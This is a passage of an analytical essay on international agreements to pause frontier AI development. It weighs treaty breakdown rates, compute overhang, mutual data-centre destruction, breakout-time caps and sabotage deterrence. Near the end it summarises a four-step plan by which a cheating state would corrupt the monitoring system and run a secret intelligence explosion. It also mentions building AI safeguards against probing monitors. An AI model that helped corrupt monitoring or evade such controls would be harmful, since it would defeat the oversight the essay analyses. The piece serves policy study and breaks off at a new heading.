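When algorithms improve slowly, the length of a pause therefore depends heavily on how fast the chips wear out. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, Meta's rate adds about ten years to the recovery, and IBM's lower rate almost stops it. If they improve 2 times a year, only the highest failure rate makes a large difference. The calculation assumes that chips fail at a constant rate, but hardware often fails more in its first months and again when it is old.

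Chips probably last longer than some supporters of dismantling think. The commenter who proposed it believed that most chips break after about five years of use. At Meta's survival rate, 62 per cent would still work after five years, and at IBM's lower rate, 30 per cent would, even without repairs.

Chips in use fail largely because of heat and electrical strain. Luria told AFP that AI processors "run so hot that sometimes the equipment just burns out". A chip stored in a dry, sealed container avoids both heat and strain, although moisture can corrode its contacts and some components on the circuit board age even without power. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for AI chips in long storage, so the first row of the table is a guess. If it is roughly right, wear will reduce the number of chips that a government keeps running under inspection but will have little effect on those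 it has stored, so a treaty cannot rely on the chips that inspectors missed to wear out over time.

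## How likely a pause is to break down

The mean delays calculated earlier are based on one *AI 2040* author's estimate that a pause has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48 per cent, which works out at 6.5 per cent a year.

The number comes from the author's supplement on the decline of the deal. Colleagues quote it as a single figure, without separate probabilities for each cause, and cite only a few precedents as evidence. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* reproduces a passage from the scenario saying that treaties can't last forever and that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, fell apart after thirty years. Astral Codex Ten adds the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it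 two years". An agreement with a mean life of 30 years has a 28 per cent chance of ending within ten, and one with a mean life of two years is almost certain to, so these precedents could support nearly any estimate.

The estimate also includes failures in which a deal degrades badly but still keeps most chips under control, whereas the formula for delay counts only breakdowns that leave the parties free to race. If a quarter of the failures in the estimate were of the milder kind, the chance of a full breakdown within ten years would be 36 per cent, and the mean life of an agreement would rise from about 15 years to 22.

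The authors use the estimate to argue against Plan S. They expect that even a well-implemented shutdown would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and they would rather spend those years building AI carefully than lose them. According to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors also think that a deal will hold only if it keeps progress moving and pays people some kind of dividend. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development halted, thinks Plan S has a chance. The disagreement is partly about how hard it is to make AI safe, but the authors say that readers who expect a deal to be stable have a reason to prefer Plan S.

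### How a deal could end

New leaders have a record of abandoning agreements. Since 2001 the United States has left the ABM Treaty on missile defences, the Iran deal and the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, each time under a president who had replaced one from the other party. George W. Bush gave notice on the ABM Treaty 11 months after taking office, and Donald Trump left the Iran deal after 16 months. Neither asked Congress to vote. An agreement signed in 2029 would face two presidential inaugurations in its first ten years. If nothing else could end it, each inauguration would need a 28 per cent chance of leading to withdrawal to match the authors' 48 per cent chance of breakdown over that period. That is high, given that five presidents after Richard Nixon kept the ABM Treaty, but not absurd. China has no fixed date for a succession, but Xi Jinping turns 80 in 2033.

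A deal can also break down over an unrelated dispute. The US and UK signed an agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy in September 2025 (Fattahi 2025, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). The US suspended it three months later over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and online safety law. Governments presumably care less about an investment deal than they would about preventing a catastrophe, but rivals also have more disputes than allies do.

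Suspected cheating is a harder problem for AI than for nuclear missiles. One critic, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, pointed out that radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A government might therefore overlook a real breach or react to an imaginary one. The critic also thought leaders would worry that the other side might trigger the mutual destruction of data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, China might gain from destroying both countries' compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's.

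Plan A deliberately puts each country's data centres within its rival's reach. Friedman argues that this creates "use-it-or-lose-it pressures" in which a false alarm could lead to sabotage or seizure. Forethought worries more that a country would hesitate to act on a true alarm because it feared retaliation. In nuclear deterrence that fear prevents attacks, but here it would protect the country that cheated. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would avoid the hesitation, but no person would be in a position to stop an attack if they recognised a false alarm.

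Fear can cause a deal to break down even if nobody cheats. Forethought estimates that once compute has accumulated under Plan A, a single project could reach superintelligence within a week, so a government that suspects its rival of preparing to break out is tempted to do so first.

Disputes over thresholds will probably be the most frequent source of trouble. The critic who raised the radar problem also objected that Plan A explains how each government can see and destroy the other's chips but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. After a phone call in which the American president and Xi shout and threaten each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The critic asked whether the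 plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and contrasted it with the World Trade Organization, whose rules are meant to settle disputes differently from how bargaining power alone would.

The AI Futures Project's side replied that its authors had debated how much structure to impose and thought their light version best. They would accept a better procedure, and thought research transparency and the threat to destroy compute would improve on the present situation even if governments settled everything else case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. With only two main parties, nobody can break a tie either, and the critic expected Beijing to reject any procedure that suited Washington.

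Such procedures have a mixed record, and they seem to help while both governments still want the treaty. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The ABM Treaty had a joint commission, and the United States complained in 1983 that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk breached the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The INF Treaty's commission met twice over a Russian missile that the United States considered illegal, without resolving the dispute.

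More frequent disputes also make a deal more likely to fail. With two serious disputes a year, each with a 3.4 per cent chance of ending the deal, half of all deals would fail within ten years. Under Plan A, the governments keep raising a capability ceiling, so they have to reach agreement repeatedly. A fixed ban would give them less to argue about, though they would still have to lower its compute limits as algorithms improved.

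The form of economic pressure on a pause would depend on its design. A shutdown imposes losses on investors immediately, while under Plan A the AI industry keeps growing, and so does its ability to lobby for looser limits. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against American export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy to be far greater.

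Other countries can unsettle a deal between the United States and China, whether or not they join it. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all have some influence over the chip supply, to bargain for exemptions, technology and security guarantees. In Forethought's scenario where Europe catches up, some European data centres would have to be where China could destroy them, and others where the United States could. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without Chinese help, so China and Europe could break out together.

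A deal may erode slowly, with no obvious moment of failure. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear sites under New START, the successor to START, in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never went back. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Better algorithms could erode an AI deal too. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one participant asked how a deal could remain stable once both governments had an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence in secret. Each government would have to fear the technology enough to refuse to use it even if the other might, which takes more conviction than signing a deal that inspectors can check.

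### What the record of arms control shows

The table lists twelve agreements with their years in force up to October 2026, rounded to the nearest year. In the first six, a few governments limited particular weapons or equipment. The others are broad treaties with many members.

| Agreement | In force | Years | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice in 1934 after failing to win parity with Britain and the United States |
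| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States left to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States left, citing a banned Russian missile |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | It reached the end of its agreed term |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Russia suspended it in year 12, during the war in Ukraine, and it later expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States left after a change of president |
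| Antarctic Treaty | 1961– | 65 | Still in force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963– | 63 | Still in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967– | 59 | Still in force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | 57 | Still in force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | 52 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 29 | Still in force, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

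Dividing the number of breakdowns by the total years in force gives a crude breakdown rate. The first six agreements had five breakdowns in 104 years, or 4.8 per cent a year, which implies a 38 per cent chance of breakdown within ten years. This counts New START only up to its suspension, and START I as a success because it ran its full term. The other six agreements have had no breakdowns in 325 years. For all twelve together, the rate is 1.2 per cent a year and the ten-year chance is 11 per cent.

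An AI pause would resemble the first group more closely, since it would limit particular hardware and depend on two rivals. But five breakdowns are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if these six agreements were a random sample, which they are not, the true ten-year chance could be anywhere from about 15 to 68 per cent. The sample leaves out North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme, which collapsed after about eight years, and the informal moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted from 1958 to 1961. Adding those two cases raises the ten-year chance from 38 to 46 per cent, close to the authors' figure. The sample also leaves out agreements that failed before they came into force.

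A treaty's legal dates also don't always show whether countries complied with it. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty from the beginning, but the treaty remained in force, so a table of treaty lifetimes counts it as a success. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missile launchers expired in 1977, but both countries kept observing it. Only the Iran deal collapsed within ten years. A broader count that included serious trouble in the first ten years would add the Soviet biological programme, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the lost New START inspections, making four of the twelve agreements.

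Some of the oldest treaties ban things that nobody badly wanted to do, such as building military bases in Antarctica. None of the twelve required a country to give up a technology that it expected to bring both enormous wealth and military dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to this for the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, but most of them had nuclear-armed allies, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons.

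Statistical studies have examined why other kinds of agreement last or break down. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna found that peace after wars between states lasted longer when the ceasefire agreement included demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or a joint commission for settling disputes, even after she allowed for how likely peace was to last anyway. In *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found that governments were more likely to break an alliance after their power shifted, their political institutions changed or they formed a new alliance with another state.

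Neither study gives a breakdown rate for an AI treaty, but Fortna's result supports the critic who wanted a procedure for settling disputes. Leeds and Savun's result is a problem for Plan A, which is designed to let China catch up. Friedman makes the related argument that the benefits that attract Beijing to the deal are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they cannot give it a reason to keep them as the balance of power changes.

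### Whether old agreements are safer

Among the first six agreements, the breakdown rate rose with age, from one breakdown in 52 years of combined life during their first decades to two in 30 years during their second and two in 21 years after that. If the six surviving treaties are included, the yearly rate is about 1 per cent in the first decade, 2 per cent in the second and 1 per cent afterwards. With so few breakdowns, both patterns could be chance.

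A pause on AI could become more or less likely to break down as it ages. Inspectors gain experience, companies adjust, and leaving becomes more shocking, which would all make a breakdown less likely. But in Gan's model, described earlier, the risk rises with age if compute keeps growing. Leaders may also become less convinced that the pause is needed. If it works, a new generation of leaders will never have seen the danger that led their predecessors to sign, particularly if there is no advanced AI left to study.

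### Whether dismantling would make a deal steadier

Supporters of dismantling could argue that it lowers the breakdown rate as well as lengthening the restart, because a cheat could gain so little quickly. They would compare how long a cheat needs to reach superintelligence with how long the other side needs to notice and respond. Under a mature Plan A, both might take days. After a shutdown that leaves the chips in place, the cheat would need about a year. After complete dismantling, it would need ten years or more, much of it spent on construction that satellites can see. A country that secretly started six months early would be only six months ahead at the end, and its rival would have had years to catch up, negotiate or attack.

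This advantage shrinks if even 1 per cent of the chips survive. Better algorithms could then cut the restart time to about two years, as calculated earlier, and make a quick breakout tempting again.

Destroying valuable hardware could also show that a government is serious. The record suggests that this works only when both sides give up something they can't easily restore. Under its nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed uranium-enrichment centrifuges and shipped nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad. The main US concession was sanctions relief, which a president could cancel with a signature, and the United States later withdrew. Under the more even INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles between them by 1991, and the treaty lasted longer than any other in the first group.

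But the INF case also shows that destroying weapons matters little if a close substitute survives. The United States had kept similar cruise missiles on its ships, and it tested a ground-launched version 16 days after the treaty ended. The interwar navies had scrapped dozens of large warships, finished and unfinished, but they kept their shipyards and designers. Within a year after the naval treaties expired, the United States and Japan had both started building new battleships.

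Dismantling might also change the politics. Companies would fight hardest before the treaty was signed and in its first years, and after a decade many of those that stood to gain from a return would no longer exist. Under Plan A, the industry with the most to gain from weaker limits would become richer every year. However, a government that expects to win the race to rebuild has less reason to fear a breakdown. China already leads in power plants, transformers, industrial robots and machine tools, as the critic of Plan A noted, while the Netherlands and Germany have most of the experience with the best lithography machines, so either side might persuade itself that it would win.

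Friedman would take almost the opposite approach, starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions and withdrawal periods, and backing them with domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes an agreement that would reach its final form in stages. Starting gradually makes an agreement easier to sign and gives the parties practice in settling disputes, but they can also take back reversible concessions more easily.

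Nobody has measured these effects. If dismantling halved the breakdown rate the authors use, agreements would last 28.9 years on average instead of 14.4, which would add about as much delay as the longer restart does. If the cost of dismantling made governments 50% more likely to leave each year, the average would fall from 14.4 to 9.6 years.

### The case that defection always pays

Some people doubt that any design can make a deal stable, since each country would gain by building AI slightly beyond any agreed limit. Dismantling compute may even strengthen the temptation to cheat, because a few thousand hidden chips are worth more when hardly anyone else has any.

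That reasoning treats the deal as a single choice, but governments choose again every year, and a breach costs them the future benefits of the deal. Suppose the deal is worth c a year to a government compared with racing, that the government discounts future benefits at a rate of ρ a year, and that the deal has a breakdown rate of h. An unanswered breach brings an extra g a year for the L years until the rival responds. Keeping the deal is then the better choice when

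g × L < c / (h + ρ)

With h = 0.069 and ρ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 8.4c. If the rival takes six months to respond, a breach is worthwhile only if it yields about 17 times as much per year as the deal does. If both governments expect the deal to fail within about five years, so that h = 0.2, the threshold drops to eight times. Pessimism about a deal therefore makes it less stable, whatever the reason for the pessimism.

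The inequality is no reassurance if a cheat can win permanently before anyone responds, since no future benefit of the deal would outweigh that. Whether the deal holds then depends on whether leaders think a rushed superintelligence would obey them. If they believe it would probably kill them too, g is negative and neither side wants to go first, even without inspections. If one side thinks its own scientists could control it, that side is tempted to cheat again. Forethought concludes that Plan A's stability depends on Washington and Beijing both staying strongly convinced, through changes of president and public opinion, that a fast race would be too dangerous.

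## What happens when a pause collapses

A pause could collapse if a new president declares the deal void, or if inspectors catch a company running a forbidden experiment and its government refuses to stop it. How long everyone else then has to respond depends mainly on what computing hardware still exists.

### From the first day to the first decade

If Plan A collapsed, both countries could start racing that day, with everything they had built since signing. The consortium of governments that runs the deal forbids any published method it thinks too dangerous, and Forethought points out that a country that walks out can apply all the forbidden methods at once. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only about a month from it in 2033. Leaders settled the Cuban missile crisis in 13 days, but Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, whereas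 neither leader here could be sure how far the other side's training had got.

If a shutdown left the chips in their data centres, a restart would take roughly a year on the earlier estimate, and less if algorithms had improved in the meantime. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, even though they could work from an expiring treaty and had inspectors who already knew the sites. Governments might therefore be able to repair the old agreement before a restart was complete, but they would hardly have time to negotiate a new one.

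If a pause collapsed after AI chips and the factories that make them had been dismantled, almost nothing would seem to happen in the first weeks. Governments would search for hidden chips, trace retired lithography engineers and pick building sites. Once satellites had spotted the sites, each government could estimate when the other would have chips. A half-built factory is also a better target for threats than a working data centre, because nobody's income depends on it yet. Diplomats would have a decade or more to negotiate if the dismantling had been thorough, and two to five years if the toolmakers had survived. They might have only about two years if 1 per cent of the chips had survived and algorithms had doubled in efficiency every year.

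| | Compute grew | Chips stayed in place | Industry dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties can do at once | Race with the whole stock, apply forbidden methods, destroy each other's data centres | Switch the old machines back on | Gather hidden chips and recall engineers |
| What they must build | Nothing, unless a rival destroys it | Nothing for the first training run | Toolmakers, chip factories and data centres |
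| Time for diplomacy | Days to weeks | Up to about a year | Two years to more than a decade |

### Why the resumed race could be faster

The short time in the table's first column comes from the compute overhang, since more chips let developers run more experiments each week. Forethought takes from the scenario's authors the estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI systems build ever better successors, about five times as fast. If C is the growth in compute since the deal was signed, then

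speed-up = C^0.7

With the growth in chips given earlier, about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040, an explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year at signing would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Nobody has measured the exponent that relates research speed to compute, and the length of the explosion is very sensitive to it. The next table shows how long the same one-year explosion would take if research speed rose only with the square root or cube root of compute.

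| Growth in compute | Exponent 0.7 | Square root | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× (2033) | 15 days | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 10,000× (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days | 17 days |

Even in the cube-root column, a race in 2040 would end before most parliaments could debate it. The very short times are less believable than the rest because of the sequential training steps mentioned earlier.

The overhang also raises the number of competitors. In the scenario, more and more companies and countries acquire enough compute during the 2030s for a fast intelligence explosion of their own, so the deal has to restrain all of them.

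Whether this makes a failed pause worse than no pause depends on how bad the original race would have been. Forethought gives two cases. If an unrestrained race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, running it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, then stockpiling chips creates a danger that did not exist before. One of the scenario's authors concedes that a collapse with the overhang intact could easily be riskier than never having slowed down, but still puts the chance of a great future at 50 per cent after a crude ten-year slowdown and 20 per cent without one.

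The argument for accepting an overhang is that spare compute lets developers use safer but less efficient designs. Today's models reason largely in written words that people can read. A more efficient design might reason in internal signals that nobody can follow. Kokotajlo argues that if the readable design needs ten times the compute, a world that keeps building data centres will have enough within a year or two, while a world with a fixed stock would be ten times slower. He also thinks new methods are riskier than larger versions of old ones. But he called Forethought's plan to ban new data centres and improve software slowly "a very reasonable alternative". If that plan collapsed, a racing country would have better algorithms but would need time to build a stockpile of compute.

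### What happened with other technologies

If overhang is a general feature of technology, it should appear in the history of other technologies. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts looked for it in 21 case studies of sudden technological progress and in 135 data series, mostly on the cost and output of manufactured goods. These contained several hundred graphs in total. The researchers looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the old trend line. Where they found that pattern, they checked whether something outside the field had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the catch-up. They also looked for banned technologies that governments had later legalised.

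They found one near match, the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. John Cobb raised it to 394 miles per hour in 1947, and it then barely changed until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could get one only after jet airliners entered service in 1958. Once Craig Breedlove put a jet engine in a car, the record rose from 407 to 600 miles per hour in a little over two years. That was still slightly short of the pre-war trend, and progress then stopped again.

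Two other graphs showed progress stalling and then jumping for technical reasons, without any interruption from outside. The capacity of optical cables stalled until three changes needed for the next generation worked at the same time, and particle accelerators stalled whenever a design reached its limits. American Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, ended completely, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, so there is no sign that brewing had suddenly become much cheaper. AI Impacts concluded that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

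The study offers three explanations for the lack of catch-up. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. After an outright ban on some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, for example, scientists adopted strict guidelines that are still tighter than the rules before the ban. Second, a ban drives away investors and students, and talent returns more slowly than money. Third, when the banned industry is a main buyer of one of its inputs, that input also stops improving. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones.

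Plan A deliberately removes most of these brakes. The AI industry keeps growing, keeps its investors and staff, and buys more chips every year. The objection that bans are lifted gradually applies to laws that a government repeals at its own pace, whereas a rival's walkout ends all the restrictions at once. So the study is decent evidence about a shutdown but poor evidence about Plan A. Even for a shutdown, the several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the idea can be tested only on technologies that an outside event interrupted while their inputs kept improving. The study discusses only a handful of cases that come close, and one of them did speed up.

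Opponents of a pause expect overhang even without a Plan A. One argued in 2023 that governments would restrict AI software but leave chip research alone, since graphics chips have many other uses. Computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Plan S as published lets chip factories expand slowly under regulation, and one reader objected that the race would then resume with much more compute. If the stock of compute grew by 20 per cent a year for ten years, it would be six times as large, and with the exponent of 0.7 an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about 15 weeks. A shutdown therefore leaves a year for diplomacy only if it also keeps the chip supply from growing.

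### The nuclear test moratorium

The informal halt to nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961 is the clearest case of rivals pausing a military technology and then resuming. Eisenhower announced in August 1958 that the United States would stop testing for a year from the end of October if the Soviet Union also stopped. Negotiations for a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union held its last test on 3 November, and neither government tested for the next 34 months, although they had no signed agreement and no inspections.

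The table gives the number of tests a year, by the Arms Control Association's count.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

American laboratories knew when the pause would start and fitted 37 tests into the seven weeks before it. An AI pause with a start date fixed in advance would likewise encourage companies to begin their largest training runs and hoard chips before the deadline.

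The nuclear testing moratorium weakened before it ended. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb two days later. On 30 October it set off the largest bomb ever tested, about 50 megatons.

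The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962. By choosing when to resume, the Soviet Union gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

Governments held about 50% more nuclear tests in 1962 than in the busiest year before the pause. From 1959 to 1962 they held 252 tests, compared with 464 if they had continued at the 1958 rate and 220 at the 1957 rate. The rush to test in 1958 inflates that year's rate, so the moratorium probably deferred many tests and prevented some. The number of tests is also a measure of effort, and it shows little about how much the bombs improved. The case is therefore stronger evidence that work can restart quickly after a pause than that it makes up the lost progress.

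In hardware terms, the nuclear testing moratorium resembled an AI shutdown that leaves the chips in place. The laboratories, test sites and staff all remained, and designers kept working on weapons they could not test. That is why the Soviet Union could hold 59 tests in the last four months of 1961.

Diplomacy eventually succeeded, but later than an AI race would allow. The superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, 23 months after testing resumed and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. Barnett's example of a temporary moratorium on above-ground tests that became permanent holds only if one ignores the two years of testing in between. Those two years were survivable because another hundred bomb tests did not give either side a final victory.

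### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A proposes to deal with its own overhang through mutually assured compute destruction, the arrangement described earlier in which each country can destroy the other's new data centres and both keep chips in reserve.

The scenario puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada because of how a seizure would go. Chinese troops could reach Mongolia quickly, and the Americans could not hold it. The staff would therefore wreck their own chips before leaving to keep them out of Chinese hands, and nobody would need to fire a missile. Kokotajlo compares this with data centres in Northern Virginia, where a missile strike could start a world war. One of the scenario's authors lists what could go wrong if the sites were farther from the rival: the two armies might fight over them, one side might seize and keep them, or both might decide that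 attacking them was too much trouble.

Mongolia would be an awkward host. One reader put its entire power capacity at about two gigawatts, roughly twice what a single site such as Colossus 2 uses, so the United States would first have to build a national-scale power system there. Friedman objects that the plan treats both hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo accepts that hosting would let them destroy the data centres too, sees this as part of what they would get in return, and says other countries could host instead.

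In a crisis the threat has to work in time. Suppose governments need three days to detect a breach, three to decide and one to destroy the machines. With the exponent of 0.7, a one-year explosion shrinks to a week once compute has grown about 285-fold, which happens in the second half of 2033 in the scenario. After that, a week is too slow. With the square root, the date moves to 2037, and with the cube root, a week stays fast enough through 2040. Kokotajlo's answer is that research logs would be public in real time, so rivals and academics would notice a dangerous experiment at once. That helps against a company that breaks the rules in the open. Forethought expects a determined cheat to proceed differently:

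1. Corrupt the monitoring system.
2. Start the explosion in secret, and keep copying the results to a safe place as it runs.
3. Prepare to defend its own data centres for as long as possible.
4. Get ready to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as anyone notices.

If the destruction comes halfway through this sequence, the cheat still has a half-finished superintelligence saved and a head start in the race that follows. Forethought suggests keeping the owner's troops out of the region around its data centres, and building safeguards into all AI systems so that they refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

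The injured government also has to want to press the button. Say that a rival's run has a probability p of leaving it conquered or everyone dead, and that destroying the data centres lowers this to q. Let D be the loss in that disaster and E the loss of the country's own AI economy when the rival retaliates. Destruction is worthwhile if

(p − q) × D > E

If a government thinks the disaster would be ten times as bad as losing its AI economy, destroying the chips is justified only if it lowers the risk by more than ten percentage points. The loss from giving up the AI economy grows every year. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036, and the rest depend on a dividend from an economy that runs on AI. The chip factories would have to be destroyed too, because in the years of fastest growth their output at the time could replace the entire destroyed stock in about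 seven and a half months, and match the number of chips that existed before the deal every two or three days. Destruction would therefore do the most economic damage in the late 2030s, when the overhang it is meant to remove is largest.

Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He described to 80,000 Hours how the threat could fail. After several quiet years, a new American president who favours AI takes office, and companies produce a plausible argument that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are doubtful but not terrified, so they leave the data centres alone. The United States goes ahead, and everyone hopes the argument was right. In the formula, these governments might put p at 10 per cent, too low to justify the cost. Kokotajlo considers this outcome much better than today's race,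 since the world would have had years to examine the safety case. But it means that the threat of mutual destruction deters a blatant grab for power and does little against a gradual or arguable breach. The missing procedure for settling disputes, which the critic raised with the AI Futures Project, would matter most in those cases.

Larger reserves might make the threat more believable. One of the scenario's authors suggests adding to them things both sides agree are safe, such as models built to be easy to inspect and chips with a safe model permanently wired in. A country that could keep its hospitals and payments running on these would lose less by destroying the rest, so E would be smaller.

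### A cap set by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met, is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The AI proposal would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke out of the pause would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, which it defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

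This differs from banning AI above some level of capability. Better models speed up the work on their successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI goes faster than the fifth before it. A harmless model could therefore leave someone who breaks the pause only a few months from dangerous AI. Regulators can lengthen the breakout time by allowing weaker models or fewer chips, and can tighten one limit in exchange for loosening the other. In the proposer's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model with twice as many.

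At the current pace, the proposer expects self-improving AI in one to two years. Doubling that to around three years would require cutting compute to a little over a third of its present level if the exponent is 0.7, a quarter if it is 1/2, and an eighth if it is 1/3. The cap would have to cover all of a country's chips, because in a crisis a government can get around a limit on each company by pooling what its companies own.

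The cap also has to shrink as algorithms improve. If they become 1.3 times as efficient each year, keeping effective compute constant requires cutting the permitted chips to about 7 per cent of the starting level within ten years. If efficiency doubles each year, only 0.1 per cent would remain. Maintaining a breakout cap for long enough therefore means gradually dismantling the permitted stock, with a new negotiation at each cut.

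The proposer would also delete the most capable models, naming GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That could set everyone back only to the level of the best model that anyone can already download, which the proposer puts six to eight months behind. Deletion would also be hard to verify, because a model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and an inspector who watches a company delete that file cannot know whether a copy exists elsewhere.

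The weak point is estimating the breakout time. Physicists can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but AI forecasters disagree by years. The proposer would aim for a breakout time of three years because the true figure might be one year, and fears that a target of one year might turn out to be four months. An error of that size would remove most of the warning time.

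During a crisis, however, this design has an advantage over mutual destruction, because the delay is already in place and no leader has to act or sacrifice an economy to get it. Iran's nuclear deal created a delay of this kind. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran kept within the main limits for another year before it began to exceed them. In early 2023, an American official said Iran could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in about 12 days. Talks to restore the deal began in 2021 and failed, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The limits had provided the intended years of delay, but the governments did not reach a new agreement in that time.

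### Threats of sabotage

Both designs assume that governments first reach an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. Under it, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by quietly corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists. Zvi regards Plan A's mutual destruction as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction.

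The main advantage of threatening to sabotage or strike a rival's AI projects is that the threat doesn't depend on the treaty that has just failed. It has most of the weaknesses of mutual assured destruction and some more. Without inspections, a government has to judge from espionage how close a rival is, and a dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one from outside. The targets are on the rival's home soil, so a strike is an act of war, while seizing a building in a third country such as Mongolia might not be. Its three proposers want data centres built far from cities to limit deaths. Covert sabotage avoids the escalation, but it doesn't deter a rival who mistakes it for a software fault.

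Stopping a rival's AI project by force also differs from nuclear deterrence. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a reason not to attack, which keeps the peace. To stop an AI project, a government has to strike first, based on a forecast, before the project has harmed anyone. If it waits until the forecast is beyond dispute, the strike achieves less. In the strike model described earlier, destroying chip factories gains the most time early on, when few governments would be frightened enough to risk a war.

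A strike can also push a project into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Outsiders learned how far it had got only when inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

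## How much a covert project could hide and how fast it would progress

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme after an attack, but a government could also start a covert AI project on the day it signed a pause, or a year earlier. The project would run on chips that inspectors had not found and might reach superintelligence while the agreement was still in force. With more chips, it would need less time, so others would have less time to discover it.

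### How many chips could go missing

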